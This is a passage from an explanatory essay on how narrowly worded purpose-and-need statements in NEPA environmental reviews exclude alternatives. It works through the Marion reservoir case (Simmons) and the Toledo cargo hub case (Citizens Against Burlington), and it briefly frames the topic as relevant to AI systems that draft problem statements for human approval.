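# Narrow purpose-and-need statements in NEPA review, and what they imply for AI planners that write the problem statement

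## What is a purpose-and-need statement in a federal environmental review?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, is the general law on environmental review in the United States. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, and the alternatives to those actions, before they go ahead. A purpose-and-need statement is a passage in such a study, usually short, that explains what a proposed project is for and what problem it is meant to solve. The agency compares the project only with options that would also meet the stated purpose and need.

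An agency, or a company seeking its permit, can therefore exclude a rival option by how it words the purpose. US courts have ruled on this practice since the 1970s. Their decisions are also relevant to a newer arrangement in which an AI system drafts both a problem statement and a set of plans to address it, and a person approves or rejects the draft.

### What NEPA requires

When a major federal action would significantly affect the environment, the responsible agency must write a detailed environmental impact statement (EIS). The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the EIS to cover the action's foreseeable effects, unavoidable harm, alternatives, the balance between short-term use of the environment and its long-term productivity, and any federal resources that the project would permanently commit.

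Companies and cities propose many of the projects that agencies review. NEPA applies to these projects because they need a federal permit, federal funds or some other federal approval, and lawyers call the party that asks for it the applicant. Judge Garcia (2024) describes an ordinary example in *City of Port Isabel v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. On May 5, 2016, the company Rio Grande LNG applied to build and run a terminal in Cameron County, Texas, for exporting liquefied natural gas. It needed approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which had to conduct an environmental review before it could give that approval. Federal funding does not always bring a project under NEPA, because the definition of a major federal action leaves out loans and similar aid where the agency lacks sufficient control over the use of the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's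 *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*.

Under NEPA, an agency must study its options properly but may then pick even the most damaging one. In *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), a dispute over a reservoir in southern Illinois, Judge Cudahy wrote that the Act "mandates a searching inquiry into alternatives, but says nothing about which to choose". In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court likewise called it a "purely procedural statute".

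The power to approve or reject a project comes from other laws, and a finished review does not by itself grant or deny approval, as the Congressional Research Service notes. For the Texas terminal, that law was the Natural Gas Act, which requires the Commission to approve an export terminal unless it finds the project inconsistent with the public interest.

Not every action requires an EIS. An agency may first write a shorter report, an environmental assessment (EA), to find out whether the effects would be significant. If they would be, the agency prepares an EIS. Otherwise, it issues a finding of no significant impact and the review ends. Agencies also keep lists of categorical exclusions, types of action that normally have no significant effect and so need neither document. An agency's choice of document can lead to a lawsuit. In the Illinois case, the Army Corps of Engineers concluded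 in an EA that flooding a square mile and a half of wetlands, woods, fields and farms would have no significant impact, and a district judge barred the Corps from issuing a permit until it had completed an EIS.

### From proposal to lawsuit

Suppose a river floods the only road to a county hospital every spring, and the county asks for federal funds to build a bypass on higher ground. That request is the proposal, and the agency that would fund the bypass has to write the review.

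The review starts with the purpose and need, two terms that people tend to run together but that refer to different things. The need is the condition that calls for relief, such as floods that cut patients off from a hospital. The purpose is what the project should achieve, such as a road to the hospital that stays open all year. Anyone with flood records can check the need. The purpose involves more of a choice, since the same floods could justify a broader aim (keeping patients within reach of emergency care) or a narrower one (a new road above the flood plain). On the stricter view in the chapter *Federal Environmental Impact Statements*, a need must also be more than something people would like to have, so economic prosperity, for instance, does not qualify.

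The agency then lists alternatives. For an EIS, section 4332(2)(C)(iii) of Title 42 calls for a reasonable range of options that are "technically and economically feasible, and meet the purpose and need of the proposal". Congress added those words on June 3, 2023. Until then the clause read only "alternatives to the proposed action". But alternatives were tied to a project's aims long before the amendment. In *The Heart of the Matter*, Kanatas and Smith (2016) trace this link to an explanation given to the Senate in 1969, which described alternatives as other ways of accomplishing the objectives of the proposed action.

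The wording of that clause may soon change. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a broad permitting law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) had a section with the same heading as the part of NEPA that contains the alternatives clause. Before the vote, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues, 2026), a letter from environmental law scholars to senators, listed "Letting Developers Define the Question" among the bill's most harmful provisions.

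The no-action alternative, which in the example means leaving the road as it is, stays on the list although it usually fails to meet the purpose. Without this baseline, readers could tell which bypass does the least damage but not how much damage any bypass would add. The 2023 wording also directs agencies to analyze the environmental harm that doing nothing would cause.

The agency shortens the list of options by setting screening criteria, which are conditions an option must meet before it gets detailed study. A tunnel might be dropped because it costs too much, or a raised road because it might still flood in a bad year. From 1978 until their removal in 2025, the regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, required agencies to discuss briefly why they had dropped an option. Courts do not expect an agency to study every conceivable option. Kanatas and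 Smith explain that courts apply a "rule of reason" that depends largely on whether an option is feasible.

The agency then compares the remaining options in detail. CEQ's regulations described the alternatives section as the heart of the EIS and required substantial treatment of each remaining option, including the proposal, so that readers could compare their merits. The agency also had to name its preferred option, if it had one.

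Next, the agency publishes a draft and invites public comment. Garcia describes a 45-day comment period under the 2020 CEQ regulations. The whole process can take far longer. The Illinois city applied for its reservoir permit in 1989. The Corps had a draft EIS by late 1994, held a public hearing that December and received more than a thousand written comments. It published the final EIS in July 1995 and issued the permit a year later. The first lawsuit, over the EA, took up part of that time.

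Opponents may sue after the decision, and the 2026 Act has just rewritten the rules for these lawsuits. NEPA previously had no broad provision on lawsuits, so most challengers relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them (Congressional Research Service, *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*). They had six years to file, and a court that found a flaw in the review could cancel the approval, a remedy known as vacatur.

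According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), challengers now have 150 days to sue, only those who commented during the comment period may do so, and a court may only send a flawed review back to the agency for correction. In the meantime, the project's approval "shall remain in effect," a phrase quoted from the November text of the bill in a critic's memo, *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Bookbinder, 2026). Someone who thinks a purpose is too narrow therefore has to comment in time to keep the right to sue, and even if they win, the approval stands while the agency redoes its work. Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to update their procedures to match.

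### Three questions in order

Judges have summarized the early stages of a review as three questions. In Simmons, Cudahy wrote that an agency preparing an EIS must decide, in order, what the project's purpose is, what the reasonable alternatives are given that purpose, and how far to explore each alternative. He cited earlier decisions of two other federal appeals courts for this sequence. The agency answers first, and a court owes its answers deference, accepting them if they are reasonable and reasonably explained.

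Courts have used a test from the APA, under which a judge may set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The judge does not redo the study or ask which option is best. According to Garcia, the court asks whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave a satisfactory explanation that rationally connects the facts it found to the choice it made. Small defects are not enough to fail this test. But in 2021, in an earlier round of the Texas terminal litigation, the court held that the Commission had acted arbitrarily by studying effects on poor and minority communities only within two miles of the sites without adequately explaining why. The Commission had itself found that some environmental effects would reach well beyond that distance. The court told it either to explain the limit or to study a different area.

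Judges apply the same test to an agency's definition of the purpose. The definition must be reasonable, but the judge need not agree that it is the best one. According to Bookbinder's earlier memo, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), the 2026 bill as introduced moved NEPA claims out of the APA and into a new section of NEPA itself. However, the existing case law on purpose and need developed largely under the APA.

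The order of the questions matters because each answer is used to judge the next. If the stated purpose is a road to the hospital that stays open all year, a reader can object that the alternatives don't include a raised road, and the agency has to account for the omission. The reader can also object if the raised road is included but gets only two sentences. The purpose itself is harder to check because only the need comes before it, and a need such as seasonal flooding is compatible with many purposes.

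Suppose the county writes that the purpose is to build a bypass on higher ground. That rules out the raised road and an emergency clinic on the near side of the river before anyone has compared costs or counted acres of wetland. The only alternatives left are bypasses along slightly different routes. As Cudahy put it, "The broader the purpose, the wider the range of alternatives; and vice versa." The agency may study the remaining bypasses carefully, take comments on them and choose the least harmful, and a reader who looks only at the comparison will find little wrong with it.

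The first draft of the purpose often reflects the views of someone who already has a project in mind. An applicant has usually chosen a site and a design before it applies for a permit. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about how much weight the applicant's goals deserve, most clearly in Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey (1991) and in Simmons. An agency that favors a project of its own has the same reason to describe the problem in terms of its preferred solution. In either case, the answer to the first question also decides much of the other two.

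## How does the wording of the purpose remove alternatives?

In *Simmons*, the dispute over purpose was about one condition, that two water users should share a single source. This seemingly technical condition ruled out every plan that gave each user its own supply, and the Army Corps of Engineers approved a dam without studying any of those plans.

### The dam on Sugar Creek

Since the 1920s, the City of Marion in southern Illinois had taken most of its water from Marion City Lake, a reservoir with a capacity of 1.1 million gallons a day. That was no longer enough, and the city brought in another 600,000 gallons a day from elsewhere. Cudahy remarked that the parties had not told the court where this water came from. It probably came from the nearby town of Herrin, since Lattuca's *Marion Timeline 1954-2016*, a chronicle drawn from the local newspaper's archives, records that Marion was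 pumping from a Herrin lake by June 1988. The water in Marion City Lake was also of poor quality and needed expensive chemical treatment.

The second user was the Lake of Egypt Water District, with 15,000 rural customers across six counties. It bought its water from an electric cooperative, which owned the Lake of Egypt and limited how much water could leave the lake. The lake's water was also of marginal quality.

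In 1989 Marion proposed to solve both problems by damming Sugar Creek, about seven miles southeast of the city. The new lake would be 20,000 feet long and 2,500 feet wide. It would yield 8.9 million gallons of raw water a day, more than five times the 1.7 million Marion was getting from its existing sources. A 20-inch pipeline would carry the water to Marion, which would sell some of it to the district.

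Rend Lake, a reservoir to the north that already supplied other towns, was an obvious alternative to the proposed lake. One of its pipelines ran within seven miles of Marion's treatment plant, while the proposed lake was twelve miles from the plant. Marion had long resisted this option. Lattuca records a fifth offer of Rend Lake water in October 1987, which the city again turned down.

James Foreman of the federal district court, the first judge to hear the case, threw out the permit that the Corps had issued based on its EA. He faulted the Corps's reasons for dismissing other single sources, including Rend Lake. He also noted that the Corps had dismissed some options because they would supply Marion and the district separately, without explaining why this counted against them. The Corps, he wrote, "never questioned the need for finding a water supply for both" users. He saw no evidence that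 only Marion could supply the district.

The Corps then wrote the full EIS that Foreman had ordered, but it considered only single sources. After publishing the final version, it learned that it had wrongly assumed Rend Lake was unavailable and prepared a supplement. By Lattuca's account, the Corps reported in February 1996 that the new lake would be better and cheaper for the city than Rend Lake. The single-source limit still excluded a short pipeline for Marion combined with some other arrangement for the district. The Corps reissued the permit that July. Landowners sued again, lost before a second district judge, and appealed only on the question of alternatives.

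### How the court reasoned

The Corps argued first that it had to accept Marion's definition of the project because Marion was the applicant and had asked for one reservoir. Cudahy, writing for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, rejected this. The court had already held in *Van Abbema v. Fornell* that alternatives are measured against a project's "general goal", a rule at odds with *Burlington*, and the Corps's own regulations required it to judge the purpose independently. The general goal here was to get water to Marion and the district, and a single reservoir was one way to do that.

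The Corps also argued that two neighbors with the same shortage had an obvious common solution. Cudahy allowed that this was possibly, "even probably", correct, since separate supplies might cost far too much. But he objected that neither the Corps nor the public could know this until somebody checked. He wrote that the Corps could justify leaving out the whole category only if the idea of separate sources were absurd. The landowners had already named a plausible candidate, the short pipeline from Rend Lake, so the idea was not absurd.

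Cudahy also found that the Corps could not skip the study of alternatives by relying on Marion's contract to supply the district if the dam went ahead, as it might have been doing. The contract depended on meeting environmental requirements, which included that study, and private parties cannot limit the public interest by agreement. Marion, though not the Corps, claimed that the Corps had considered separate sources, but the court found only bare assertions that two projects would cost more than one, with no concrete proposals or cost figures.

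In July 1997 the court reversed the lower court's decision and ordered the permit vacated. Lattuca reports that Marion had by then spent about $2 million on the project and that the Corps decided in August not to contest the ruling.

State data give a further reason to doubt that the two users had the same problem. Hecht and Knapp (2008), in *Data for Assessing Drought Vulnerability of Illinois' Community Surface Water Systems*, cite a 1989 study of each system, which found that Marion's supply would fall short in a drought of the severity expected once in 20 years. The district's supply would last through a 50-year drought at the level of use at the time. So Marion lacked water, whereas the district complained mainly about water quality and depending on the cooperative, and a remedy for one would not necessarily help the other.

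### Where Marion gets its water now

Marion kept pursuing the lake. According to Lattuca, a November 2000 Corps report again called it the city's best option. The Corps reversed its position in 2006. *Marion's reservoir plan hits obstacle* (Sack, 2006) reports that Colonel Raymond Midkiff of the Corps told the mayor in a letter that Rend Lake water was available to both Marion and the district, and that the district could also draw on another reservoir, Cedar Lake. The Corps therefore concluded that the dam did not comply with guidelines under the Clean Water Act, which governed the permit.

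The dam would do much more damage than pipelines from the existing lakes. It would flood 6.2 miles of Sugar Creek and about four miles of other streams, and destroy more than 40 acres of wetlands. The pipelines would temporarily disturb streams at the crossings and have little effect on wetlands.

Marion signed a contract with the Rend Lake system and, by Lattuca's account, was due to start buying its water in late 2009. In 2023 all of the city's drinking water was surface water purchased from that system, according to the City of Marion's *Consumer Confidence Report* (2024). The district stayed with the Lake of Egypt. Hecht and Knapp found the district still buying water there in 2008, and *Utilities & Infrastructure in Marion, IL*, a compilation of federal records, lists it as a surface-water system that does not purchase its supply from another system. The two users ended up with different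 sources, which confirms that separate supplies were workable but doesn't prove that a shared lake would have been worse.

Marion's officials had a serious argument against relying on Rend Lake. In 2006 the city's water commissioner objected that too many communities would depend on it. In May 2018 the main pipe out of the Rend Lake plant burst, and Marion's supply stopped. All the water leaving the plant went through that pipe, according to the Carbondale Times' *Water line break at Rend Lake shuts off water*. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the system served more than 175,000 people and that Marion ordered its hotels, restaurants and bars to close. Crews finished the repair two days after the break.

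Anthony Rinella, Marion's mayor at the time, blamed federal judges. *He thought it was an earthquake* quotes him complaining that they had put a crayfish and a lamprey ahead of the water supply. The court in *Simmons* required a comparison of alternatives but did not put the animals first. The Corps itself found against the lake nine years later.

The burst pipe is a good reason to have a backup, but it only weakly supports the single-source condition. The Sugar Creek plan would also have sent Marion's share through one pipeline. When Marion joined the Rend Lake system, it intended to keep pumping from its old reservoir at a reduced rate, according to Hecht and Knapp. The Carbondale Times' *Potential sale of Du Quoin Lake slowed by need for survey description* mentions that Marion later sold its city lake to a private developer for $1.5 million. If resilience was the aim, the purpose could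 have called for a supply that would survive the failure of any one source. Then both the dam and the Rend Lake pipeline would have needed a backup.

### A purpose that nobody wrote down

The Corps never explicitly stated that the purpose was to supply both users from one source. The district court had to "fill in the blanks", as Cudahy put it, by inferring that purpose from how the Corps had conducted the study.

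A narrow purpose can therefore take effect without appearing in the purpose-and-need statement. An agency can write a broad statement about meeting the region's water needs, then drop every option with two sources at the screening stage. The surviving options will be the same as if the statement itself had ruled out two-source options, but someone who checks only the statement will miss the restriction.

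The list of rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them can reveal how the purpose was framed. In the 1991 EA, the Corps had dismissed some options because they used separate sources, and Foreman inferred the assumption behind the study from those dismissals. But several conditions can produce the same pattern of rejections. If two-source plans also cost the most, an agency can say that it screened on cost, and the list of surviving options alone won't show which condition it applied. Cost figures for the rejected options would help, but there were none in *Simmons*.

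### The mechanism in terms of sets

The effect of a purpose statement can be written down exactly. Let *A* be the set of all feasible options, and treat a purpose *P* as a list of conditions. Then *S(P)* is the set of options that meet every condition on the list:

*S(P)* = { *a* in *A* : *a* meets every condition in *P* }

Adding one more condition may remove some options or none, but it cannot add any, because every option that meets the longer list of conditions also meets the shorter one. This is true whether the agency writes the condition into the purpose statement or applies it later as a screening criterion.

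Next, let *h(a)* be the environmental harm that option *a* would do, with a higher number meaning more harm. The cost of narrowing is the harm of the least harmful option under the narrow purpose, minus the harm of the least harmful option under the broad one:

cost = min *h(a)* over *S(narrow)* − min *h(a)* over *S(broad)*

This loss is never negative, because the best option on the narrow list is also on the broad list. The formula leaves out the no-action alternative. It applies only if at least one option meets the narrow purpose, which is a safe assumption when the applicant has worded the purpose to fit its own project.

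The result depends on the narrow purpose keeping all the conditions of the broad one. If an agency replaces one condition with another, neither set of alternatives has to contain the other, and the difference can be positive or negative.

The table below applies the model to five options that resemble those in *Simmons*. The harm scores are invented.

| Option | Harm score (invented) | Supplies both users | Supplies both from one source |
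|---|---|---|---|
| New lake on Sugar Creek for both | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Long Rend Lake pipeline to both | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| Rend Lake for Marion, Cedar Lake for the district | 30 | Yes | No |
| Rend Lake for Marion, more Lake of Egypt water for the district | 20 | Yes | No |
| Rend Lake for Marion, nothing new for the district | 15 | No | No |

Four options meet the purpose "supply both users", and the least harmful has a harm score of 20. Adding "from one source" to the purpose leaves two options and raises the lowest harm score by 25 points, to 45.

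Further conditions can make the outcome even worse. In 2006 Marion's mayor told Sack that the city would prefer its own water supply. If the purpose also required a source that Marion owned, the only action left on the list would be the applicant's project, the new lake. The lake's figure is 80, which is 60 worse than the result under the broad purpose.

But a narrow purpose can be harmless. Suppose the long pipeline to both users scored 18 instead of 45. It would be the least harmful option under both purposes, so the single-source condition would not lead to a more harmful choice, even though it still removed two options. Cudahy left room for this when he allowed that the Corps might be right about a single source. But nobody can tell whether a condition is harmless without scores for the options it removes, and an agency that has screened those options out has no reason to produce the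 scores.

Even the broad purpose rules out the last option in the table, because that option does nothing for the district. Foreman also faulted the Corps for never asking whether Marion's project had to supply the district at all. On the invented scores, requiring the project to supply "both users" loses another 5 points compared with a purpose of supplying Marion alone.

### What a narrow purpose takes away

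NEPA does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option, so the 25 points in the example are not a forecast of extra damage. The Corps could have studied all four qualifying plans and still approved the lake, in which case the harm would have been 80 under either purpose.

The narrow purpose removes the lake's strongest competitor from the comparison. Under the broad purpose, the Corps would have had to publish a study in which the lake scored 80 and a pair of separate supplies scored 20, and then explain why it still preferred the lake. Under the narrow purpose, the best alternative in the study scores 45, and the official who signs the permit and the public may never learn that an option scoring 20 was available. In *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), an early and influential NEPA decision that Kanatas and Smith quote, the D.C. Circuit explained that the Act is meant to put all possible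 approaches before the decision maker, including abandoning the project, because a good decision is otherwise unlikely.

In Marion, by Lattuca's dates, the Corps still favored the lake three years after losing in court. It changed its mind in 2006 under the Clean Water Act guidelines, which give more weight than NEPA does to the existence of better alternatives. A project manager told Sack that the Corps would not rule in the city's favor unless the city could offer a more compelling reason for needing its own source.

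A single harm score also leaves out much of what an agency has to weigh, including price and the risk of a burst pipe. An official might reasonably accept more flooded land for a more reliable supply. That choice is easier to defend when the review includes figures for both flooding and reliability.

### When the purpose is too broad

A purpose with too few conditions also causes a problem, because it allows too many alternatives. Suppose the purpose in *Simmons* had been "to improve water security in southern Illinois". The dam and the pipelines would qualify, but so would water rationing, a new treatment plant or a reservoir in another county. Mending leaks would qualify too, since Hecht and Knapp report that Marion was losing some of the water it bought from Herrin through them. Each option could be any size and could be combined with the others, so the list would be endless.

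In *Burlington*, the D.C. Circuit warned against purposes so broad that an infinite number of alternatives would satisfy them. No agency can study them all, and a challenger could always point to one that was missing. Under the rule of reason an agency need not study them all, but courts have no formula for how many are enough. In a 1979 dispute over how many alternative sites regulators should have compared with the one at Seabrook, New Hampshire, the First Circuit wrote that no single rule determines how many alternatives, or which kinds, an agency must study.

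In guidance it has since withdrawn, CEQ (1981) said that when options differ only in degree, an agency needed to study only a reasonable number of examples, provided that they covered the full spectrum. CEQ illustrated this with a proposal to designate wilderness in a national forest, where the protected share could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. An agency that studied only 0, 5 and 10 percent would have three alternatives but would tell readers nothing about protecting half the forest.

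Sampling works less well when the options differ in kind. There is no midpoint between a dam and a leak-repair program, so an agency that can't study everything must choose which kinds of option to include. That choice can remove alternatives as effectively as a narrow purpose, and it may be harder to spot. A vague purpose therefore also lets an agency steer the study.

A workable purpose needs some conditions, and each should follow from the need. Marion's risk of running short in a drought is a reason to require more water for Marion but not, without further evidence, to require that the district's water come from the same lake.

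## May an applicant's own goals define the purpose?

Marion wanted one reservoir to serve two water users, and in 1997 the Seventh Circuit held that the Corps could not simply adopt that goal as the project's purpose. The D.C. Circuit had been more accommodating six years earlier, in *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (Thomas and Buckley, 1991). In that case, a cargo airline insisted on moving to Toledo, Ohio. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied no other location in detail, and the court upheld the agency's choice of alternatives.

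### A cargo hub for Toledo

In the late 1980s Burlington Air Express operated from a World War II hangar at Baer Field, an Air National Guard airport in Fort Wayne, Indiana. The company looked at 17 sites in four midwestern states for a new base and chose Toledo Express Airport. It liked the local work force, the airport's operating record and zoning, and the short distance to major highways, Detroit and Chicago. The Toledo-Lucas County Port Authority, which proposed expanding the airport, wanted a cargo hub because it expected one to create a thousand jobs and, after three years, bring almost $68 million a year to the local economy.

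The Port Authority planned to build a ramp for cargo planes, a warehouse for sorting freight and a fuel farm, and later to lengthen a runway. It needed the FAA's approval and submitted its plan in February 1989. A park half a mile from the airport has a tents-only campground and one of the world's twelve oak savanna communities. People who camped there or lived nearby formed Citizens Against Burlington, which sent the FAA 25 letters about the draft EIS, and individuals sent more than 300 others. According to *Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington* (Kirsch and Rippy, 1991), the Environmental Protection Agency also objected, calling the draft inadequate and the project environmentally unsatisfactory.

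In its final EIS, published in May 1990, the FAA studied two options in depth: approving the Port Authority's plan and taking no action. It briefly described several others and explained why it had set them aside. The agency approved the plan in July, and the group sued five days later, arguing mainly that the FAA should have studied keeping Burlington in Fort Wayne.

### How Thomas reached his answer

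Judge Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, began with the word "alternatives", which NEPA does not define. He reasoned that the discussion of alternatives must stay within what is feasible because its purpose is to inform the public and the official who decides. An alternative is reasonable, he wrote, only if it will bring about the ends of the federal action, so "[t]he goals of an action delimit the universe of the action's reasonable alternatives".

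Thomas said that the agency should define the goals at the outset and that a court should uphold its definition if it is reasonable. The agency must look hard at whatever bears on the purpose. It should take into account the needs and goals of the parties to the application, and it should always consider the views of Congress, as far as it can determine them from the law that authorizes it to act and from other congressional directives.

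He then set two limits. Goals must not be so unreasonably narrow that only one of the environmentally benign alternatives in the agency's power would achieve them, because the EIS would then be a "foreordained formality". They also must not be so unreasonably broad that an infinite number of alternatives would achieve them.

The argument in the Toledo case was that Congress had told the FAA to "nurture aspiring cargo hubs" but had not given it the job of choosing where airports go. The Port Authority hoped a hub would revive the region's economy. Under this argument, the FAA could therefore define its goal as launching a new hub in Toledo to help the local economy. It did not have to study a hub in Fort Wayne in detail, because one there would not achieve that goal.

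This seems to breach the first limit, since only one course of action remained. Thomas may have seen no breach because of the words "in the agency's power". The FAA could approve or refuse the Toledo plan, but it could not order Burlington to stay in Indiana. On that reading, the limit does little to restrain an agency that only approves or refuses applications, because such an agency seldom has another way to achieve the goal.

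The goal also combined the wishes of two parties. Burlington needed a hub, which several airports might have provided. Toledo wanted jobs, which a factory might also have provided. Either aim alone leaves a fairly long list of options, but a hub for Burlington that also benefits Toledo has to be near Toledo. Burlington's schedule added a third condition. The FAA rejected the four other airports in the area, partly because expanding them would take longer than Burlington was willing to wait, and that left one option.

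### Buckley's dissent

Judge James Buckley dissented from this part of the decision. He accepted that Toledo Express might well be the only suitable airport, but he wrote that neither the public nor the FAA could know that, because the agency had not looked into the sites Burlington had rejected. Cudahy later made the same complaint about Marion's single source.

Buckley had examined the record for the basis of the FAA's conclusion. Burlington's consultants had written a confidential report on the 17 sites, but the EIS did not summarize it or even indicate whether the FAA had seen it. The consultants told the agency in a letter that their overall business judgment favored Toledo, which is a weaker claim than saying no other site would work. Burlington admitted in its comments that it would have preferred to stay in Fort Wayne. A principal obstacle was that Toledo had offered a better financial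 package.

In April 1990 Fort Wayne's airport authority told Burlington that it could offer financing similar to Toledo's. Burlington replied warmly in May that it would look to Fort Wayne if anything upset the Toledo plan. These letters were not in the record when the FAA prepared the EIS, but commenters had read in the newspapers that talks had reopened, so the FAA asked Burlington about them. The company's chief executive wrote back in June that Burlington had no viable alternative to Toledo, and the agency took this as confirmation. The FAA asked the right question, but only of the company that stood to gain from the answer. Buckley said the agency had accepted a "Toledo-or-bust" position, and he thought NEPA required some skepticism toward such self-serving statements.

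He also answered the argument about the FAA's powers. The agency could not tell Burlington where to go, but it could refuse to approve or fund the Toledo plan, and the EIS was supposed to inform that decision. If the FAA refused because Fort Wayne was feasible and would do less damage, Burlington would still be free to pick another city.

The FAA's analysis of the no-action alternative had a related flaw. The agency wrote that without the project Toledo would forgo 750 jobs and $17 million in the first full year of operation. Buckley pointed out that most of Toledo's gain would be Fort Wayne's loss. Burlington's payroll in Fort Wayne was $8 million, and its payroll in Toledo would start at $9 million. Turning down the project looked expensive for Toledo, but nationally the hub would mostly move jobs from Indiana to Ohio.

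Burlington moved to Toledo. The company later took the name BAX Global and became part of the German logistics group DB Schenker, which closed the hub in 2011. Two decades of flights are good evidence that Toledo was a workable site, but neither the flights nor the review shows how Fort Wayne would have compared.

### A goal that the agency had not written

Kirsch and Rippy made a different complaint. They concluded that Thomas had supplied the goal of reviving Toledo's economy himself, although he objected to courts doing that and said that the agency defines the goal and the court defers. The EIS did not state the goal that he upheld. Under the heading of need, the FAA mentioned its duty to review the airport's design, the need for a longer runway and its mandate to help establish cargo hubs. It discussed economic growth only as a benefit of the project.

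Deference means less if judges may infer a goal after the fact, because they can choose one that fits the alternatives the agency happened to study. The *Simmons* courts also inferred a purpose from the agency's conduct, but they then asked whether the Corps had justified it, whereas Thomas used the goal he inferred as the justification.

Kirsch and Rippy blamed the confusion on agencies that combine purpose and need, and proposed separating the two. An agency would first state the need objectively, and the need alone would set the range of alternatives, including those outside the agency's jurisdiction. The agency would then state the purpose, which could reflect its mission and policy and would explain why it preferred one way of meeting the need.

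Their example is a region that is short of electricity, where a company wants to build a nuclear reactor. The need is for more electrical capacity, so the EIS must compare different ways of providing it. The purpose is to license a nuclear plant. If the regulator merges the two and writes that the "purpose and need" is to supply power, encourage the nuclear industry and stimulate the regional economy, only the reactor qualifies, and the EIS has no real alternatives to discuss.

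Under this scheme, courts would review the need more fully, under the rule of reason, because a judge can check a claimed shortage of electricity against evidence. They would give the purpose much more deference because it is a policy choice. Kirsch and Rippy's model was *Druid Hills*, a 1985 decision about a parkway in Georgia. The need in that case was better transportation along an east-west corridor, and the highway agency had also considered a subway and light rail. The Eleventh Circuit found the agency's study of alternatives adequate.

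The proposal is sensible, but it would not have settled the Toledo case by itself. When Kirsch and Rippy tried to write the FAA's missing statement of need, they described the need as a permanent hub for Burlington at Toledo Express. They conceded that studying only two alternatives was unobjectionable under that statement. An agency can define a need too narrowly, just as it can a purpose, so separating the two helps only if someone insists that the need describe a problem and leave out the solution. Kirsch and Rippy thought that the FAA's statement might have failed such a test, but the challengers had not attacked it. They therefore regarded much of Thomas's discussion of goals as unnecessary to the result, and they advised future challengers to dispute the statement of need during the comment period.

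The 2023 amendment creates another difficulty for Kirsch and Rippy's scheme, because alternatives must now meet the purpose *and* need. Under their scheme, an option that meets the need but not the purpose would have counted as an alternative. The present wording gives an agency a textual reason to leave it out.

### The general-goal rule

Citizens Against Burlington had relied on *Van Abbema v. Fornell* (1986), in which the Seventh Circuit reviewed a Corps permit for a coal-loading facility on the Mississippi. The court said that NEPA calls for a study of "alternative means to accomplish the general goal of an action", not the means by which a particular applicant can reach his own goals. It also said that the fact that an applicant doesn't own another site is only marginally relevant, if at all, to whether feasible alternatives exist.

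Under this rule, the Toledo study probably should have considered Fort Wayne. If the general goal was a hub where Burlington could sort its freight, the airport it already used was an obvious candidate.

Thomas rejected the rule because he could not see how to apply it. He wrote that *Van Abbema* did not explain how to distinguish general goals from specific ones, or who should do it. He took this to mean that the reviewing court would, and he thought courts had no business choosing an agency's goals. The agency couldn't do it either, since it "cannot redefine the goals of the proposal that arouses the call for action".

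The objection has some force, because anyone can restate a goal more generally. Marion wanted a dam to provide a single source of water, in order to supply two users and so make southern Illinois more secure against drought. The phrase "general goal" doesn't determine how general the goal should be. In *Simmons* the court chose the goal of supplying water to both users.

Judges can also define a purpose too broadly. In *City of Angoon v. Hodel* (1986), an Alaskan case, a private party wanted to build a log-transfer facility on its own land. The Corps described the purpose as a safe and cost-effective way to move timber cut on that land. A district judge replaced this with "commercial timber harvesting". The Ninth Circuit reversed because it found the Corps's version more balanced than one framed as a broad social interest. Under the judge's wording, the Corps might have had to study logging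 in places where the applicant owned no timber.

But Thomas's own test calls for a similar judgment. A judge who asks whether a goal is unreasonably narrow has to compare it with a broader goal the agency could have adopted. The judge may defer more to the agency, but still has to consider how general the goal should be.

A federal judge in Maine had already suggested a practical way to answer this question in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), which Kirsch and Rippy describe. The applicant wanted a cargo terminal on Sears Island that it could expand to six berths. The judge held that such a preference could exclude an otherwise reasonable alternative only if it bore "a rational relationship to the technical and economic integrity of the project". After reviewing the challengers' proposals, the judge found that several sites off the island were not reasonable in the circumstances, but that the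 Corps should have studied some other layouts on the island.

A condition passes the test if the project would not work without it. In Toledo, the FAA said that Burlington's fully loaded jets needed a longer runway to reach the West Coast. The runway length passes, because a cargo hub needs planes that can take off full. The requirement that the runway be in Ohio is harder to defend on technical grounds. It might pass on economic grounds if the other cities could not finance a hub, but someone would have to examine their offers to find out.

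The Seventh Circuit narrowed the general-goal rule in *Environmental Law and Policy Center v. NRC* (2006). The power company Exelon had asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to approve a site at Clinton, Illinois, for a possible new reactor. Environmental groups argued that the Commission should have considered energy efficiency, since reducing electricity use might make another power plant unnecessary. The Commission had excluded efficiency programs because it defined the purpose as generating baseload power, the steady supply that a grid needs around the clock, and those programs don't generate power.

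The court upheld the Commission. Exelon sold power on the wholesale market and could not make households and businesses use less of it. The court also found the purpose broad enough to allow a comparison of reactors with other ways to generate power, including coal, gas, wind and solar.

This is hard to reconcile with the remark in *Van Abbema* that an applicant's lack of another site hardly matters, because the applicant's line of business mattered a great deal in the 2006 decision. The two decisions can still be consistent if a company's role in the market is a more basic limit than the land it owns. A developer can buy another site, but a wholesale generator that insulated homes to reduce demand would be in a different business. The region's need is a problem for this reading, though. If the underlying problem was a gap between supply and demand, reducing demand would solve it just as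 well, and the Commission's purpose left that option out.

### The landfill at Eagle Mountain

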